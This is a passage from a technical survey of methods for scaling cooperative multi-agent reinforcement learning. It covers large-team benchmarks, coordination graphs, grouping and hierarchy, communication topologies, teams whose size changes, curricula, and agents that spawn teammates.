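
The largest runs used Neom, a task that Mahjoub and colleagues designed to test large numbers of agents. The agents stand in a line, and each picks a value so that the line forms a repeating pattern, such as 1, 0, 1, 0. Each agent observes only whether it is in the correct position and which actions it has taken. The team's reward depends on how close the whole line is to the pattern, with a bonus for a perfect match.

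This requires very little coordination because no agent's correct value depends on what the others choose. An agent could try its options one by one until the indicator turned on, then repeat that choice. The patterns have two, three or five different values, so this would take at most five steps. The shared reward makes the task hard to learn. It runs from −1 to 1 before the bonus, and one agent out of 1,024 can change it by at most about 0.002.

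Sable's return with 1,024 agents held steady at about 25, which Mahjoub and colleagues take to mean that 40% to 50% of agents reached the right value. Agents choosing at random would be right 50%, 33% and 20% of the time on the three patterns, or 34% on average, so Sable's agents did not do much better than chance. Independent PPO began well and then got worse. MAT needed more than the 80 GB of memory available, and at the sizes MAT could run, Sable beat it only narrowly. These runs are good evidence that Sable fits a thousand agents on one processor, but they provide little evidence about whether it can coordinate them.

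### Learning from recorded runs

Training on recorded data avoids new trials, but it is harder with large teams. Ten robots with five moves each have 9.8 million joint actions, so a million recorded steps can include at most a million of them, even if the warehouse never leaves one state. A critic may badly overestimate the value of the rest, and without new trials, nothing corrects the error. Separate policies can also fail together even when each one copies good runs. If robot 1 went first in half the recordings of a crossing and robot 2 in the other half, robots that copy their own parts independently will succeed only half the time.

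Oryx, the offline method from Formanek and colleagues, addresses both problems by combining Sable's architecture with a new training rule. Its critic learns only from actions that appear in the recordings, and its decoder chooses the agents' actions in sequence. They tested it on Connector, where each agent leaves an impassable trail on its way to a target. With few agents, Oryx did only a little better than MAICQ, an earlier offline method whose agents choose their actions separately. With about 23 or more, Oryx came close to the expert's score, while MAICQ reached about 25% of it. Oryx kept its lead as the team grew from 30 to 50 agents on a grid of fixed size.

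The expert was Sable, which also produced the recordings. A method can therefore match the expert without solving the task, and one with the same architecture as Sable may copy its behaviour more easily. Formanek and colleagues chose Connector because adding agents doesn't always make a task harder. On StarCraft, for instance, methods tend to do better with ten marines against eleven than with five against six.

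Lee and colleagues' method, MAC-Flow, keeps decentralised execution. It first trains a joint flow policy $\mu$, which turns random noise $\mathbf{z}$ and all the observations into a joint action like those in the recordings. It then trains one small policy $\mu_i$ per agent to minimise

$$-Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \mu_i(o_i, z_i) - [\mu(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{z})]_i \right\rVert^2,$$

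so that each agent imitates its own part of the joint action and also seeks a high team value. On StarCraft, these policies chose actions about 14.5 times as fast as diffusion-based methods. The average score matched the best diffusion method on the original maps (15.6 for both) and was lower on the randomised ones (13.1 against 14.0).

The test with 40 agents is much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues trained on 50 recordings of agents moving to landmarks and judged the result from plots of the paths, without reporting scores. Each agent only had to reproduce its own recorded path. They also show that the method fails in a game where two agents must move in opposite directions. The joint policy learned both solutions, but the individual policies lost them because each agent has its own noise, which the agents can't use to agree on one solution.

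### Faster simulators

Many of these experiments depend on simulators that run many copies at once on the same chip as the network. A method that ran on all 45 of Mahjoub and colleagues' tasks used 9 billion steps, with ten runs of 20 million steps on each task, plus 40 tuning trials per task. Aina and Ha needed about twelve hours to train a single robot in their tunnel. Fast simulation particularly helps methods such as PPO and Sable, which discard their data after each round of updates and so avoid learning from stale experience.

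But a fast benchmark isn't necessarily suitable for large teams. Mahjoub and colleagues found that each agent's observation grows with the number of agents in the StarCraft, particle and Connector simulators, and that the warehouse simulator has no simple way to keep the difficulty comparable as robots are added. Level-Based Foraging was too slow beyond 128 agents. Even Neom ran too slowly to tune the methods at the largest sizes, so the runs with 1,024 agents used settings from runs with 16.

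## Groups, hierarchy and communication

MAT and Sable take in every agent's observations at every step, but most robots need to coordinate with only a few others at any moment. Designers therefore link only some pairs of agents, divide the team into groups, put managers above workers, or limit who sends messages to whom.

### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph links pairs of agents whose actions affect each other. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, write the team's value as a sum over agents and linked pairs (leaving out some scaling factors):

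$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} f_i(a_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

$E$ is the set of links, $f_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s action by itself, and $f_{ij}$ is the payoff for the two actions of linked agents $i$ and $j$. Without links, this is VDN. One link is enough to represent the game from Son and colleagues that VDN and QMIX got wrong, because the pair's payoff table can hold all nine rewards.

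A full graph has $n(n-1)/2$ links. For forty robots with five moves each, a state has this many pair payoffs:

| Graph | Links | Pair payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No links (VDN) | 0 | 0 |
| Line, or star around one robot | 39 | 975 |
| Every pair | 780 | 19,500 |

A table of joint actions would need about $9 \times 10^{27}$ entries. Böhmer and colleagues' method, DCG, uses one network to compute every pair's payoffs from the two agents' histories, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of links.

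The robots can no longer each maximise their own value, since every payoff depends on two moves. They pass messages along the links instead. Agent $i$'s message to agent $j$ gives, for each action $j$ might take, the best total that $i$'s side of the graph could then achieve:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \ne j} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big],$$

where $k$ runs over $i$'s other neighbours. Suppose robot 2 shares one crossing with robot 1 and another with robot 3. Each pair earns 1 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if both wait and −1 if both go. Robot 2 earns an extra 0.5 for going, because its parcel is urgent.

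1. Robot 1 can secure a payoff of 1 whatever robot 2 does, by doing the opposite, so it sends the values (1, 1). Robot 3 sends the same.
2. Robot 2 adds up the messages and its own values. Going is worth 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 and waiting is worth 2, so it goes.
3. Robot 2's message to robot 1 has a value of 2 if robot 1 goes and 2.5 if it waits, so robot 1 waits. Robot 3 waits for the same reason.

Message passing finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops, but may not if it does. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proves that when every pair of agents is linked, finding the best joint action is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a close approximation. In the paper's tests with random payoffs, message passing found the best joint action less often as the number of agents grew. A graph without loops avoids this problem but has at most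 $n-1$ links, which is 39 of the 780 possible for forty robots. The paper's method uses only such graphs and chooses a new one at every step, assuming that few pairs need to coordinate at once.

Leaving out links can make learning fail. Böhmer and colleagues had 8 agents hunt 8 prey on a grid. Two adjacent agents that tried to catch the same prey together received a reward of 10, and an agent that tried alone was penalized. With a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0 because they learned to avoid the penalty by never attacking. DCG with every pair linked solved the task in every run. When the links formed a line, a cycle or a star, some runs came close to the best result and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened between agents without a link, so no payoff function could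 learn from them.

On StarCraft maps, DCG did about as well as VDN, so its pairwise payoffs added little. This supports Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' suspicion that StarCraft units rarely have to make risky moves at the same time.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the same approach to tasks with safety limits. One network serves all pairs, with separate outputs for the task and for safety. The agents choose the actions with the highest $Q_{\text{task}} + \lambda Q_{\text{safety}}$. If action A scores 10 for the task and −5 for safety, and action B scores 9 and −1, agents choose A when $\lambda = 0$ and B when $\lambda = 0.5$. An operator can therefore make the team more cautious by raising $\lambda$, without retraining. In tests with 3 to 10 agents spreading out to cover landmarks, one trained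 model gave better trade-offs than rival methods that had to be retrained for each one. The theory assumes that agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's movement, so it doesn't cover robots that block each other in an aisle.

### Dividing the team into groups

Groups restrict coordination more than sparse graphs do, because agents in different groups don't coordinate at all. If forty robots with five actions each are split into groups of five, each group has 3,125 joint actions. If each robot sends its state to the rest of its group, the fleet sends 160 messages per step, compared with 1,560 if every robot sends its state to all the others.

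What the team loses depends on which pairs the division separates. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs*, calculate a limit on the loss before any planning starts. Two robots outside each other's range $R_{ij}$ can't interact until they have closed the distance $D_{ij}$ between them. At top speeds $v_i$ and $v_j$, this takes at least

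$$\tau_{ij} = \left\lceil \frac{D_{ij} - R_{ij}}{v_i + v_j} \right\rceil$$

steps. If the pair's interactions can add or subtract at most $\lambda_{ij}$ per step, ignoring them changes the value of a fixed policy by at most

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_{ij}\,\gamma^{\tau_{ij}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda_{ij} = 1$, a range of 2 cells and a speed of one cell per step, $q_{ij}$ is 10 for robots already in range, 3.9 for robots 20 cells apart and 0.06 for robots 100 cells apart. If each group plans its best policy while ignoring the others, the team loses at most twice the sum of $q_{ij}$ over the separated pairs, compared with the best central plan. The factor is two because ignoring those interactions can lead the groups to underestimate the best plan and overestimate a poor one.

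Wang and colleagues choose the groups that make this sum as small as possible. In a five-agent problem, these groups lost 56.0% less than a uniform division, 28.8% less than grouping by distance, and 25.3% less than grouping by the size of the possible interactions alone. With 8 to 20 agents, the method beat grouping by distance, was not clearly different from a uniform division, and did worse than grouping by the size of interactions. The sum is a worst-case limit, so the division with the smallest sum doesn't always lose least. The groups also stay fixed, and the theory again assumes that robots can't block each other.

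Other methods learn the groups. In SOG, which Geng and colleagues describe, the team regularly picks some agents as conductors, and each conductor organises the agents it can see. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (2025) presents a method that splits a group during training when its members become too different, and can also merge groups. Some researchers train teams of language models to choose their own organisation.

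Roles are groups defined by behaviour. In ROMA, a network assigns each agent a role based on its local observations, and the role determines the weights of the agent's policy. RODE groups actions by their effects and gives each role one set of actions, so each agent explores fewer options. Restricting actions this way fails when every role needs the same basic actions, such as moving in StarCraft. LDSA, a later method, keeps all actions available and represents each subtask as a vector. Each agent picks the subtask that best matches its history.

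Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, instead ask a small language model which agents should coordinate. It reads a short description of each agent's observation at the start of an episode and returns a weight for every pair. These are average returns on four tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | QMIX | Fixed graph (DCG) | Learned graph (DICG) | Language model's graph |
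|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a heavy object | −12.8 | −8.6 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Speaker and listener | −18.6 | −21.2 | −23.2 | −16.9 |
| Each agent knows only the other's goal | −29.9 | −28.2 | −35.1 | −34.4 |
| Reach a target despite an adversary | 6.4 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 62.9 |

The language model's graph did best on three tasks, but these results are weak evidence that it can find the right links in a large team. The second and third tasks have only two agents, so only one link is possible. The last column also shows the best of five language models. The smallest one's graphs scored −19.0 on the first task and −45.1 on the third, worse than every other method Gupta and colleagues tested.

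### Managers and workers

Groups still need something to divide the work between them. Geng and colleagues classify methods by whether some agents direct others and whether each agent's policy has more than one level.

| | Single-level policies | Multi-level policies |
|---|---|---|
| **All agents equal** | QMIX, MAPPO, independent PPO | RODE: each agent chooses a role, then its moves |
| **Managers direct workers** | Feudal Multiagent Hierarchies: a manager sets subgoals for workers | rare |

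Managers are associated mainly with larger teams, and multi-level policies mainly with longer tasks. Suppose a manager sends each of eight groups of robots to one of four zones. It has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ options, far fewer than the fleet's $9 \times 10^{27}$ joint moves. If it decides every five steps, a delivery 100 steps away is only 20 decisions away. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per decision, the delivery's discounted value is 0.12 of its reward, compared with 0.00003 for an agent that applies the same factor at every step.

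The workers either learn to reach their goals or are driven there by an existing controller. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes the second approach. A learned policy picks a nearby waypoint for each agent, and a safe low-level controller drives the agent towards it for a fixed number of steps.

In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one manager sends goals to ten foraging agents every five steps. At the easiest difficulty, all the methods achieved high returns, and a flat method learned as efficiently as the paper's hierarchical one. The paper's method also did well at harder difficulties, which had larger grids. Two other hierarchical methods, which relied on the environment's rewards, failed in the more complex scenarios. A hierarchical method therefore also needs a good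 way of rewarding each level of the hierarchy.

Ten agents is not a large team, and other tests of managers have been similar in size. Geng and colleagues report that one method, FCRL, ran into limitations beyond six controllers. A manager that observes every worker also has the same problem as a centralised critic, because its input grows with the number of agents.

### Who sends messages to whom

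If every agent broadcasts to every other, n agents produce $n(n-1)$ deliveries per step. Messages to one peer, or to about $\log_2 n$ peers, are much cheaper:

| Agents | Broadcast | About $\log_2 n$ peers each | One peer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 240 | 64 | 16 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 240 | 40 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 700 | 100 |

Choosing which peers each agent communicates with is the hard part. Each of the $n(n-1)$ possible links among $n$ agents can be on or off, so there are $2^{n(n-1)}$ patterns, which is 4,096 for four agents and about $2 \times 10^{72}$ for sixteen.

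In neighbour-only messaging, each agent sends messages only to the nearest agents. This suits robots that may collide, but information spreads slowly. If 100 robots stand in a line and each messages only the next one, a message takes 99 steps to reach the far end.

Gated messaging lets each agent decide when to send. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), the decision depends on the agent's observation, its recent messages and how much of its bandwidth it has used, and each message takes only 4 bits. With few messages, each one matters more. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) warns that such methods may not work well over unreliable channels, where losing a critical message can make the policies much worse. (The traces in Aina and Ha's tunnel avoid the choice of recipient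 altogether, because any robot nearby can read them.)

*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) uses targeted messaging, training each agent to choose a move, whether to send a message, and to whom. During training, the algorithm sorts agents into soft groups every few steps, which makes them more likely to message agents in similar groups. To judge a message, it compares the recipient's predicted value with and without that message, much as COMA does for actions. Each agent sends at most one message per step. Vora and colleagues report that the method still worked with hundreds of agents, where earlier methods of learned communication got worse. Their pursuit task had about 12 times as many controlled agents as earlier work.

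*Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ExpoComm, which uses fixed communication links rather than learned ones. It numbers the agents and has each one send messages to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, either all at once or one per step in turn (the one-peer version). In that version with eight agents, agent 0's information reaches agent 1 in the first step, agents 2 and 3 in the second, and agents 4 to 7 in the third. With 100 agents, it reaches everyone in seven steps. Because agents must pass on what they have received, their messages come from a network with memory, trained so that the messages reflect the state of the whole system.

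They tested it on maintenance planning for infrastructure with 100 agents. These are average scores relative to an expert-designed rule, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | No messages (QMIX) | One random peer | ExpoComm, one peer | ExpoComm, seven peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated system | 12.9 ± 6.9 | 21.9 ± 6.0 | 27.3 ± 13.3 | 27.8 ± 5.7 |
| Correlated system | −40.2 ± 96.4 | −65.1 ± 65.1 | 19.2 ± 23.9 | 17.3 ± 22.7 |
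| Offshore wind farm | 65.6 ± 0.5 | 66.7 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 1.3 | 66.2 ± 0.4 |

ExpoComm doubled the score on the first task. On the second, its average was much higher, but the runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Communication made almost no difference on the wind farm task. Messaging one peer worked about as well as messaging seven and took a seventh as many messages. Li and colleagues left out methods that needed more than 40 GB of memory, including one that learns which agents should communicate.

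### Assumptions that may not transfer

Any of these designs can fail if its assumptions are wrong for the task. Feng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to attend and reorder*, argue that grouped and hierarchical methods depend too heavily on hand-made choices, such as fixed roles and fixed subtask lengths. Geng and colleagues make a similar point about subgoals. In one study, the designers wrote one set of subgoals for collecting trash and another for defending in basketball, and neither is likely to help with the other task. Geng (2026), in *Scaling Up Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Heterogeneous Modular Architectures*, still concludes that hierarchical, modular designs are the way to scale up.

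Feng and colleagues offer a flat alternative, in which each agent uses attention scores to reorder its observations. With the same settings throughout, it beat the best existing methods on StarCraft tasks of various sizes, some with hundreds of agents. This is good evidence that flat methods don't have to stall at that size, but StarCraft is a lenient test, since even DCG's pairwise payoffs added little there. The evidence that flat methods do stall is also mixed. MAT ran out of memory with 1,024 agents, which is a limit on computing rather than coordination, and QMIX without messages did as well as ExpoComm on the 100-agent wind farm.

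Some of these assumptions are also more likely than others to hold when the task changes. Wang and colleagues' limit uses the robots' speeds and interaction ranges, which stay much the same when the orders change, although the possible rewards may not. ExpoComm only requires the agents to be numbered. A list of subgoals or roles describes one particular task, so a designer who expects the task to change has more reason to have the system learn the list than to write it by hand.

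## Agents that join or leave the team

An operator trains ten warehouse robots. Later, two of them go in for repair, or the operator buys five more for the busy season. If the newcomers run copies of the fleet's own policies, only the numbers are new. (Robots that another supplier trained bring habits of their own, which is a harder problem.)

### Kinds of openness

In an open multi-agent system, the agents or tasks can change while the system runs. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, divide openness into three types:

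- Agent openness: agents join or leave. The change may be permanent, as when the operator scraps a robot, or temporary, as when a robot goes to charge.
- Task openness: tasks appear or disappear, like customer orders.
- Type openness: an agent's own abilities, preferences or goals change. A worn battery, for example, shortens a robot's range.

A change in an agent's ability can affect the team much as its departure would. A robot with a broken lift can no longer fetch shelves, though it still takes up space.

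Credit assignment also becomes harder when agents join or leave. If a robot leaves halfway through a delivery and another finishes the job, the reward arrives when the first robot is no longer there to learn from it. Saleh Abadi and Soh trained DQN and MAPPO on a small firefighting task and found that openness made learning unstable and lowered performance. They attribute this to misassigned credit, though a changing environment can destabilise learning even when credit is correct.

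The Dec-POMDP has a fixed set of agents, so it can't describe such a system. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, build on an extension called the open Dec-POMDP. It has a population of possible agents, and at each step a subset $I$ of them is active. One function gives the probabilities of everything that happens next:

$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', I' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, I).$$

The next active set $I'$ therefore depends on the state and the joint action, just as the next state $s'$ and the joint observation $\mathbf{o}'$ do. An inactive agent neither acts nor observes, and it continues from its old history when it returns. For example, after a robot spends 50 steps at the charger, its memory of the aisles is 50 steps out of date.

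### What changes, when, and what adaptation is allowed

Hu and colleagues suggest asking three questions before judging whether a method adapts: what changes, when it changes, and what adaptation is allowed. In the warehouse, the number of robots may change while the floor and the orders stay the same. The number may change only between shifts, so that it is constant within each shift, or it may change during a shift. The operator may have to run the old policies unchanged, or may be able to give them the new team size as an input, train them further, or train new ones from scratch.

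Hu and colleagues also distinguish the adaptability of a learning method from that of a policy. Independent PPO can train a team of eight or a team of fifteen, but the policies from either run may work only at the team size used in training. Hu and colleagues do not expect any method to cope with every change. If a method fails when its assumptions are broken, the failure shows where its limits are, provided the researchers state which assumption the test broke.

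### Ten robots become eight or fifteen

When agents join or leave, the first problem is any network input whose length depends on the number of agents. Suppose each robot's network has 20 inputs, two for the position of each of ten robots. If the team grows to fifteen, the network needs 30 inputs but has no weights for the extra ten. If the team shrinks to eight, four inputs are empty, which never happened in training. A robot that observes only the three-by-three patch around it avoids this problem.

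Learned roles can also be tied to identities. If the robots share one network that takes each robot's index number as input, robot 7 may have learned to serve the far aisle. That aisle goes unserved when robot 7 is in the repair shop, and a new robot numbered 11 would have an index that never appeared in training.

Even with inputs that fit and no fixed roles, the division of labour may suit only one team size. Suppose, as before, that a round trip takes 40 steps and the workstation unloads a parcel every 5 steps, so eight moving robots keep it busy. A fleet of ten might learn that each robot should park 20% of the time. If the robots keep this habit at other team sizes, the results are as follows:

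| Robots | Robots on the move | Parcels per step | Best share of time to park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 15 | 12 | 0.20 at most | 47% |

Eight robots deliver 20% less than they could. Fifteen robots are four more than the workstation can serve, and if the extra robots block an aisle, the team may deliver less than it did with ten. This is consistent with the earlier warehouse experiment, in which independent PPO trained with four robots did worse as more were added because the robots collided more often.

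### Padding, masking and networks that accept any number

The simplest way to handle a changing team size is to set a maximum, say fifteen robots, and give the network inputs for all of them. Padding fills the unused inputs with placeholder values such as zeros. Similarly, action masking prevents the policy from picking actions that are currently unavailable.

Padding makes the inputs fit, but the network learns nothing about larger teams. The gradient for a weight in the first layer is proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is always zero never changes. If the fleet trains only with ten robots, the weights for robots 11 to 15 keep their random starting values, which begin to affect the output when those robots join. The padded input also has no room for a sixteenth robot.

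Other networks accept any number of agents because they combine the agents' features by attention or pooling, like the critics described earlier. One example from Hu and colleagues is UPDeT, a transformer that treats the things an agent observes as a set, so one policy can run in teams of different sizes.

When the number of agents n changes, the way their features are combined matters. Suppose a robot's feature is 1 if it is waiting at the workstation and 0 otherwise, and three robots are waiting. If the fleet grows from ten robots to fifteen, the sum stays at 3 and the maximum at 1, but the mean falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The sum therefore gives the length of the queue, and the mean gives the proportion of the fleet in it. However, a sum can grow beyond the range it had in training. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the agents'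 features in a policy designed for changing sets of agents and tasks. These four numbers stay the same if every agent is duplicated, so the team's size can't be determined from them alone.

### Copying one policy into teams of other sizes

Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication...*, tested how well a policy works when the team size changes. Their agents collect objects on a grid of 49 by 25 cells, and a manager assigns each agent either the whole floor or one half of it. An earlier version of their network used one input map for each agent's position, plus one for obstacles and one for objects, so four agents needed six maps and five agents needed seven. The new version shows all nearby agents on a single map without identifying them, so it always needs three maps. With four agents, removing the identities did not measurably hurt learning.

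They trained four agents, each with its own policy, for 30,000 episodes. They then picked one of the four policies, copied it into every member of a new team, and compared the result with agents that had trained at the new size from scratch:

| Agents | Training from scratch (episodes) | Reward of copies, no further training | Best reward of copies after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | +12.6% | +29.3% |
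| 4 | 30,000 | −7.1% | not tested |
| 5 | 50,000 | −3.6% | +10.9% |

The results without further training are averages over the choice of policy to copy. With four agents, the team size hasn't changed, so the 7.1% loss comes from replacing four specialised policies with four copies of one. The individually trained agents had divided their region into smaller areas, while the copies spread evenly over it. The loss with five agents is smaller, so adding one agent seems to have done little harm in itself.

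The gain with three agents is less impressive than it looks. The copies collected almost the same number of objects as the agents trained from scratch, so their higher reward probably came from fewer collisions. The copies had also trained for three times as long.

Further training started from copies of the policy with the best average result. With five agents, the copies needed only 5,000 more episodes to overtake a team trained from scratch for 50,000. An operator who already has a trained policy therefore needs 90% fewer episodes. An operator without one must also do the original four-agent run, which brings the total to 35,000 episodes, or 30% fewer. The copies' lead over the scratch-trained team peaked at 20,000 episodes and had fallen to 3% by 50,000.

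Adding or removing one agent is a mild test. Takahagi and colleagues also ran copies in teams of six and eight, but they only mapped where the agents collected objects and had no trained teams of those sizes for comparison. The agents assigned to the whole floor did concentrate on the half the others left uncovered. Training a team of eight from scratch takes many episodes in this task because eight agents with five possible assignments each have 390,625 combinations, and being 99% sure of meeting every one takes about 6.8 million episodes.

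### Training with random team sizes

A policy that will run with several team sizes can also be trained with several. If each episode has between five and fifteen robots, with every size equally likely, training uses the padded inputs for all fifteen robots and covers both short and long queues. However, each size gets only about 9% of the episodes.

The robots also need a way to tell how large the team is. Leaving the parking space helps when there are eight robots but doesn't help when there are fifteen, and a robot with a three-by-three view may not be able to tell how many there are. Giving each robot the current team size as an input is an example of what Hu and colleagues call context conditioning.

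Random team sizes are particularly important when the agents control the size themselves. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) let agents create new teammates, and note that simple exploration often gets stuck with very few or very many agents. They therefore draw a random starting size and a random upper limit for each training episode, and include the limit in the agents' observations. For their methods based on Q-learning, they also gradually raise the probability of trying to create a teammate, so that the agents learn to work in small teams first.

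### Growing the team in stages

A curriculum trains on easier versions of a task before harder ones, and here the easier versions have fewer agents. Aina and Ha did this in their tunnel by adding one robot at a time and freezing the others. Other methods keep the whole team learning and add several agents at a time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *From Few to More*, trained StarCraft units in battles of 5 against 5, then 10 against 10, then 15 against 15. They argue that small battles are good practice for large ones because each unit sees only part of the battlefield, and because a large battle turns into a small one as units die. They compared three ways of carrying over what the units had learned:

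- Buffer reuse mixes stored experience from the smaller battles into the new training data, with padding to make the sizes match.
- Distillation adds a penalty when the new policy's choices differ from those of the old ones.
- Model reload starts the new stage with the old network's weights, which requires a network that accepts any number of agents.

Model reload worked best. Without a curriculum, independent Q-learning never won a battle of 15 against 15, even after 7.5 million steps.

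Their second test was a battle between armies of 50 in the MAgent simulator, which they approached in steps of ten. The table gives the average number of the 50 enemies that each method killed, for the pooling that worked best with the curriculum:

| Method | Pooling | With curriculum | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | maximum | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| A2C | maximum | 47.7 | 36.4 |
| PPO | sum | 38.3 | 1.1 |
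| ACER | mean | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Every method did better with the curriculum, but no kind of pooling was best in every environment. Sum pooling worked best in StarCraft. The curriculum also had to be designed by hand, and Wang and colleagues found that its schedule made a large difference.

The agents that do best in a small team may not be the ones that adapt best to a large one. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this by keeping several teams and selecting among them:

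1. They train K separate teams at a small size, using MADDPG, a method with centralised critics, and attention networks that accept any number of agents.
2. To double the size, they combine the teams in pairs, including each team with a copy of itself. This gives $K(K+1)/2$ larger teams for each role, such as predator or prey.
3. They match the larger teams across roles and train every combination at the new size.
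4. They keep the K best teams for each role and repeat from step 2.

With two roles and K = 2, there are three larger teams per role and nine combinations to train at each stage. The combinations can be trained in parallel, so the method takes little extra time but much more computation.

In one game, sheep look for grass while wolves hunt them. Long and colleagues began training with 3 sheep and 2 wolves and doubled the numbers three times, to 24 sheep and 16 wolves. At the largest size, their sheep earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. With 6 sheep and 4 wolves, a plain curriculum that only cloned every agent at each stage did no better than training from scratch, but it did better at larger sizes. They tested all the sheep against wolves from their own method, which may have favoured sheep trained alongside similar wolves. However, the method also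 did best in a game with no opponents, where up to 24 agents had to occupy separate food locations.

They also took the policies from the largest stage, cloned every agent and ran the doubled population with no further training, so that 24 food collectors, for example, became 48. Their method did much better than both the plain curriculum and training at the largest size from the start. But the scores are scaled relative to the other methods, so they show which policies performed best after the doubling, not how much performance any of them lost.

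### Agents that create other agents

In most open systems, the environment or an operator decides who joins. In fluid-agent reinforcement learning, the agents decide. Sharma, Precup and Perkins define a partially observable fluid stochastic game as

$$\langle \mathbb{I}, S, \mathcal{L}, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, T, \{Z_i\}, \{R_i\}, \gamma \rangle.$$

The set $\mathbb{I}$ now contains all agents that could exist, and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ contains those alive in state $s$, so the current team size is $n = |\mathcal{L}(s)|$. $Z_i$ gives the probabilities of agent $i$'s observations, and the other symbols have their usual meanings. Every living agent has a "spawn" action that adds one agent to the team, unless the team is already at its size limit. Agents cannot remove each other.

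The paper's first theorem is that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in which the agents' strategies don't change over time. The proof treats agents that don't exist yet as players whose only action is to do nothing. This turns the fluid game into an ordinary game with a fixed number of players, and Fink proved in 1964 that such games have an equilibrium. Ignoring the strategies of the unborn agents then gives an equilibrium of the original game. The strategies in this proof depend on the full state, which agents with partial views can't observe.

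Under the second theorem, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if the game has a fixed length, every agent can see what the others did in earlier steps, and no agent forgets anything. In such an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is also the best response from any later point in the game, which rules out empty threats. For example, a robot might threaten that if another robot enters its aisle, it will spawn until everybody's share of the reward is tiny, but carrying out the threat would hurt it too. The proof puts the agents' simultaneous moves in an order, but hides each move from the other agents until the step is over. It then works backwards from the last step, using Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium.

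Neither theorem indicates how large the team will be. That depends heavily on how the designer pays the agents. In one of the experiments, predators hunt prey on a grid and need two predators next to a prey to catch it. Each predator receives

$$r_i = \text{pay for captures} - \frac{c_{\text{spawn}} \times \text{agents spawned}}{n} - c_{\text{step}},$$

where $c_{\text{spawn}}$ is the cost of creating an agent, which the team shares, and $c_{\text{step}}$ is a small cost that each agent pays at every step. The designer can pay for a capture in two ways, shown here with a reward of 5:

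| | Size-constant pay | Size-inverse pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent receives | 5 | 5/n |
| Team total with 2 agents | 10 | 5 |
| Team total with 10 agents | 50 | 5 |

Under size-constant rewards, the team's total reward grows with the number of agents even if they catch no more prey. With 42 prey, an extra agent that arrives early can add up to 210 to the total without catching anything, so spawning one is worthwhile even with a penalty of 50. VDN and MAPPO grew the team to its limit of ten, but independent Q-learning and independent PPO, in which each agent maximises its own return, did not.

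Under size-inverse pay, with a spawn cost of 10, the learning method matters even more. Suppose two predators catch 20 prey, which earns the team 100, or 50 each. Six predators that catch all 42 earn 210, minus 40 for spawning four agents, which leaves 170, or about 28 each. Leaving aside step costs, a method that maximises the team's total should therefore expand the team, while one that maximises each agent's return should not. In the experiments, teams trained with VDN settled at about six agents, while those trained to maximise each agent's own return tended not to spawn more. Size-inverse pay is the better match for an operator who cares about parcels, because the total counts each parcel once, but it works only with a learning method that maximises the total.

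Sharma and colleagues then compared the fluid team with fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, in episodes with about 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey. For a fair comparison, they penalized the fixed teams for every agent beyond two. The penalty for a team of ten was 80, most of the total reward of 100 for catching 20 prey. Small teams did best when prey was scarce, and large ones when it was plentiful. The fluid team spawned more agents when there was more prey, and it was competitive with the best fixed team at every prey level.

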